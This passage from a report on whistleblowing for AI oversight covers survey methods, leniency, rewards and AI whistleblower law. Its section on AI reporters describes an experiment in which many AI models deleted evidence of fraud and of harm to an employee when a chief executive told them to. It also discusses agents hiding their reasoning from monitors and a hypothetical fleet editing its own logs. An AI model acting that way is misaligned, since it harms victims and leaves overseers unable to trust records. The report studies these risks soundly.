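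*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a related method by a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two of its factories and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For a random group of workers, the system kept every "yes" but changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this in advance, so workers knew that a recorded "yes" wouldn't prove they had complained.

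| Type of harassment | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with random reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

The increases count only answers that workers intended. Because the researchers knew how many answers the system would change, they could remove the false ones from the total:

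intended share = (recorded share − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

If the system records 24% of workers as saying "yes", about 5% meant it.

Friendly conversation before the questions had a weaker effect, as did leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. An older technique asks people to roll a die in private and say "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. Many people say "no" anyway, which removes the protection for everyone else, so Boudreau and colleagues had the system change the answers instead.

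The script also assured workers that it was safe to report a problem, and some may have responded to that assurance without understanding the random answers. The method depends on trust in whoever runs it. The researchers had to discard 101 interviews because one interviewer hadn't followed the procedure. The workers were reporting harm to themselves, and Boudreau and colleagues point out that a witness to someone else's harm, as the engineer would be, may get less from reporting it.

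The chain could have an outside firm ask the five people who see the fleet most whether it has exceeded its mandate. The firm would add some false "yes" answers to protect people who report, so a "yes" would lead to a recount but never to discipline by itself. If the firm always changed exactly one answer in each group of five, the manager could infer from two recorded "yes" answers that at least one was real. Deciding at random whether to change each person's answer would protect them better but make the monthly estimate less precise.

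### Holding a report until someone else makes one

Some people would report a problem if they knew they weren't alone. A reporting service can hold a dated report in confidence and release it only when a second person reports the same thing. This might have helped staff at Boeing. According to Wilson and colleagues, whistleblowers there had each seen safety hazards but didn't know about each other, which made it easier for the company to dismiss their complaints one at a time.

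The drawback is that a second report may never come. If five people at the chain each have a 40% chance of noticing the copies, the results are:

| Share of noticed cases that each person reports | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 5% |
| 50% | 67% | 26% |
| 80% | 85% | 51% |

If the promise to hold reports raised the reporting rate from 20% to 50%, the controller's chance of learning of the copies would still fall from 34% to 26%. Holding reports would help only if the reporting rate reached about 60%.

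The Bangladesh survey found that many victims were the only one on their team. Among teams with at least one victim, the chance of a second was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. The researchers interviewed only some members of each team, so they probably missed some second victims. Even so, they conclude that an employer that waits for two complaints will miss most cases.

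The chain could let reporters choose whether to have their reports held until a second person reports the same problem, and ask them after two weeks whether to release them anyway. If someone reports that the fleet can edit its own logs, the chain shouldn't hold the report, because the evidence might be gone before a second person noticed.

### Leniency for people who took part

The supervisor started many of the extra copies, so reporting them would mean reporting herself. Some of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had also taken part in the wrongdoing they exposed. A company that punishes everyone involved will probably lose some of its best-informed witnesses.

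Suppose the chain would demote her if it learned what she had done, which would cost her $20,000. The copies are worth $7,500 to her because they help her meet her target, and there is a 10% chance that the chain finds them even if she says nothing. Confessing would cost her $27,500, while staying silent has an expected cost of $2,000, so she stays silent.

Suppose the chain promises not to punish the first participant who comes forward. Confessing first would then cost her only the $7,500. Staying silent has a higher expected cost if her chance of punishment is above 37.5%. The chain already has a 10% chance of finding the copies itself, so she should confess if she thinks another participant is at least 31% likely to confess first (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.31 ≈ 0.38). If the chain also adjusted her order target, she would lose nothing by confessing first.

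Leniency therefore works best when the participants don't trust each other, and may achieve little between old friends. It could also let the operations manager start the growth, collect his bonus for a year and then escape punishment by reporting his own staff. The chain should make everyone return what they gained, require a full account, and reduce, but not waive, the penalty for anyone who ordered others to take part.

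Governments also offer leniency to companies. Debevoise describes a US Department of Justice programme under which a company can usually avoid prosecution if it reports its own misconduct within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets other conditions. The company can qualify even if the whistleblower has already gone to the department. The programme covers crimes, and there appears to be no equivalent for a company whose AI system has outgrown its mandate.

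### Paying people to report

The SEC, the main US financial regulator, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker propose a similar office for AI, possibly with a higher percentage because AI staff may give up very well-paid careers.

The engineer who fears retaliation expects a net loss of $70,000 if she reports. Suppose a regulator would fine the chain $1.44 million, the amount the copies earn in a year, and she still thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone acts. A reward of 10% of the fine is worth 0.3 × $144,000 = $43,200 to her, which isn't enough. A 20% reward is worth $86,400, so she would report. But if the chain made retaliation rare, she would report without a reward.

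Offering employees a percentage of the fine for reporting a violation is useful only if the fine is large. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so even with a 30% share, an OpenAI employee could receive at most $300,000, compared with average stock-based pay of $1.5 million. Beri and Baker recommend sanctions high enough to offset what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. The reward also has to be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together and share the difference.

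Reasonable evidence suggests that money encourages people to report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied corporate fraud and found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

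The usual objection is that payment could weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker call the experimental evidence conflicting. Most of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample had moral motives, but only four had used a process that could have paid them, so the sample is poor evidence of how people would respond to a reward.

Rewards also attract weak tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Awards are usually for older tips, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they show how much sorting the tips need. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30–50 employees handle them, which would mean about 500 or more tips each per year. They argue that false tips do little harm unless someone is punished because of them, but a true warning about a growing AI system could wait a long time behind them.

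Rewards can also lead staff to bypass their employer. The SEC reduces this problem by treating an internal report as if the SEC had received it the same day, provided the whistleblower contacts the SEC within 120 days. Rewards also depend on political support. According to Debevoise, the SEC paid only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep decline, so an engineer can't rely on a reward that might arrive years later.

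### What the law protected in December 2026

The law protects some people who report AI risks, but it mostly doesn't cover reports of an AI system's ordinary growth beyond its mandate. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) is an analysis of the main US proposal, written for groups that support whistleblowers. The table compares that bill with laws already in force.

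| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Staff of advanced AI developers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Other staff and smaller harms |
| EU whistleblower directive, in force | Current and former employees, applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Growth that breaks only a company's own rules |
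| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security vulnerabilities, and some serious dangers | State law and outside evaluators |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the reporter every month. These rules don't help the retail chain's engineer, because her employer doesn't develop advanced AI models. She would have to rely on general employment law, which, according to Wilson and colleagues, often protects only reports of illegal acts. The extra copies violate the chain's mandate but probably don't break any law.

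In the EU, companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and staff may also go directly to the authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. That channel is useful for someone who works on such a model, but a complaint about a retailer's purchasing system would normally go to a national authority. People who go public have protection under the EU's whistleblower directive only in limited cases, such as when the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent.

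The US bill would cover more people than SB 53, and they would need only a reasonable belief that something was wrong. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. They would have to show only that the report contributed to their employer's action. Employers couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected report.

The bill protects reports of serious danger only when the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object to this condition because a company could point to almost any response and argue that the reporter had no protection. They also want a presumption of retaliation if a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch give the example of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her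 job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. With a presumption, the company would have to prove its version in court.

The bill would also leave out many employees of outside evaluators such as METR, because they don't work for the AI company they are testing. A 2002 corporate fraud law had a similar gap. According to Gitau and colleagues, the US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

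Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but that it was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

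The same deadline applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and undergo independent reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two main authors, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December the other, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only state AI laws that are less strict. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. An earlier draft of the wider package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also included a section to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

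After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The New York Times (reprinted in The Indian Express) that reporting such incidents was "still voluntary". California already requires reports of the most serious incidents, but as of early December there was no general federal requirement. Even a strong reporting law would need to protect staff, because a company can report only what they tell it.

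### AI systems as reporters

An AI system has no salary or bonus to lose. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI systems already doing other work at AI companies should report misconduct they come across. As AI systems take over more research, human staff may no longer understand it well enough to notice a problem.

In one of the essay's examples, an AI agent improving training software discovers that an outside account can access unreleased models and that the person who assigned its task has switched off the security alerts. The agent sends the evidence to an internal channel without telling that person. In another, someone has removed three safety tests. The agent checks the records, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, and doesn't file a report.

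Even small error rates could produce many false accusations. Suppose the chain's AI agents review 10,000 tasks a week, ten of which involve growth beyond the mandate. If they report nine of those ten and wrongly report 1% of the rest, the controller receives about 109 reports, of which only 8% are correct. If they wrongly reported only 0.1%, nearly half of the reports would be correct.

A manager could also plant false evidence for an AI agent to find, or a company could quietly disable its reporting channel. To avoid warning a suspect, the agent may need to hide its notes and reasoning from the person it works for, but a misbehaving system could use the same secrecy to plan. The essay recommends keeping the notes and reasoning visible to independent monitors.

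It argues that the extra loss of privacy would be small, because AI agents would use only the access they already have and companies are planning extensive monitoring anyway. Staff may disagree, and if the supervisor knows that the assistant she uses all day can report her, she may stop asking it whether something is allowed. The chain could limit AI reports to breaches of the fleet's mandate and have a person check the server bills before anyone investigates an employee.

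AI systems may also protect the company instead of reporting it. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 AI models that they were monitoring staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, and instructed them to protect its profits, obey its chief executive and delete messages that could create legal liability. The models then saw messages from an employee who had found evidence of fraud and was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive wrote that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked for the employee's messages to be deleted.

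Rivasseau ran the test ten times with each model. Twelve of the models deleted evidence in at least half of their runs. Across all 160 runs, the models deleted evidence in 105, tried to get help in 16, and refused or took no useful action in the other 39. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted anything, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time.

The experiment used a single scenario with unusually forceful instructions, and some models may have recognised it as a test. Ten runs are too few to show that a model is safe, since one that never deleted evidence in them might still do so up to 31% of the time. Rivasseau ran the tests in January 2026, and developers have released newer models since then. But the results are a good reason not to let the operations manager write the instructions for an AI system that monitors his fleet. The controller should write them, and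 the system shouldn't be able to delete records.

Some developers don't yet want their models to report wrongdoing on their own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in the essay, calls such reports "unintended behavior" and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see what looks like serious wrongdoing by an organisation. An approved internal channel would be safer than leaving a model to decide whom to email, but a company should first test the channel with planted breaches and measure how often the model makes false reports.

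### Trade secrets, dangerous information and malicious reports

Companies have good reason to limit what people disclose when they report a problem, because a warning about a model might reveal to competitors how it was trained. But the engineer can often describe a problem without revealing trade secrets. She could report that the fleet has 160 copies and permission to edit its logs without explaining how it chooses suppliers.

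US trade secret law allows an employee to give confidential details as evidence, in confidence, to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. Wilson and colleagues note that this exemption doesn't cover giving them to the press or a competitor. Employment contracts should explain the exemption in plain words, since some staff believe that any outside report would break their agreement.

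Some information could be dangerous to send, even to an official. Suppose a tester at an AI developer finds that a model can give instructions for making a biological weapon. Her report could describe the risk and identify the test record without including the instructions. An investigator with the right clearance could then read the record on the company's secure system. The company would have to preserve the record from the moment the report arrived, so that nobody could delete it first.

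Reporters can also lie, perhaps to damage a rival. The controller can protect an innocent manager by checking the server bills before she questions him or tells anyone else about the accusation. If the bills show 100 copies, the chain has lost only a few minutes to a false report. She should punish a reporter only for knowingly lying, because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake will wait to report until they are certain. Debevoise also warns companies not to ignore a complaint just because it is vague or inflammatory, since it may contain one real problem among several baseless claims.
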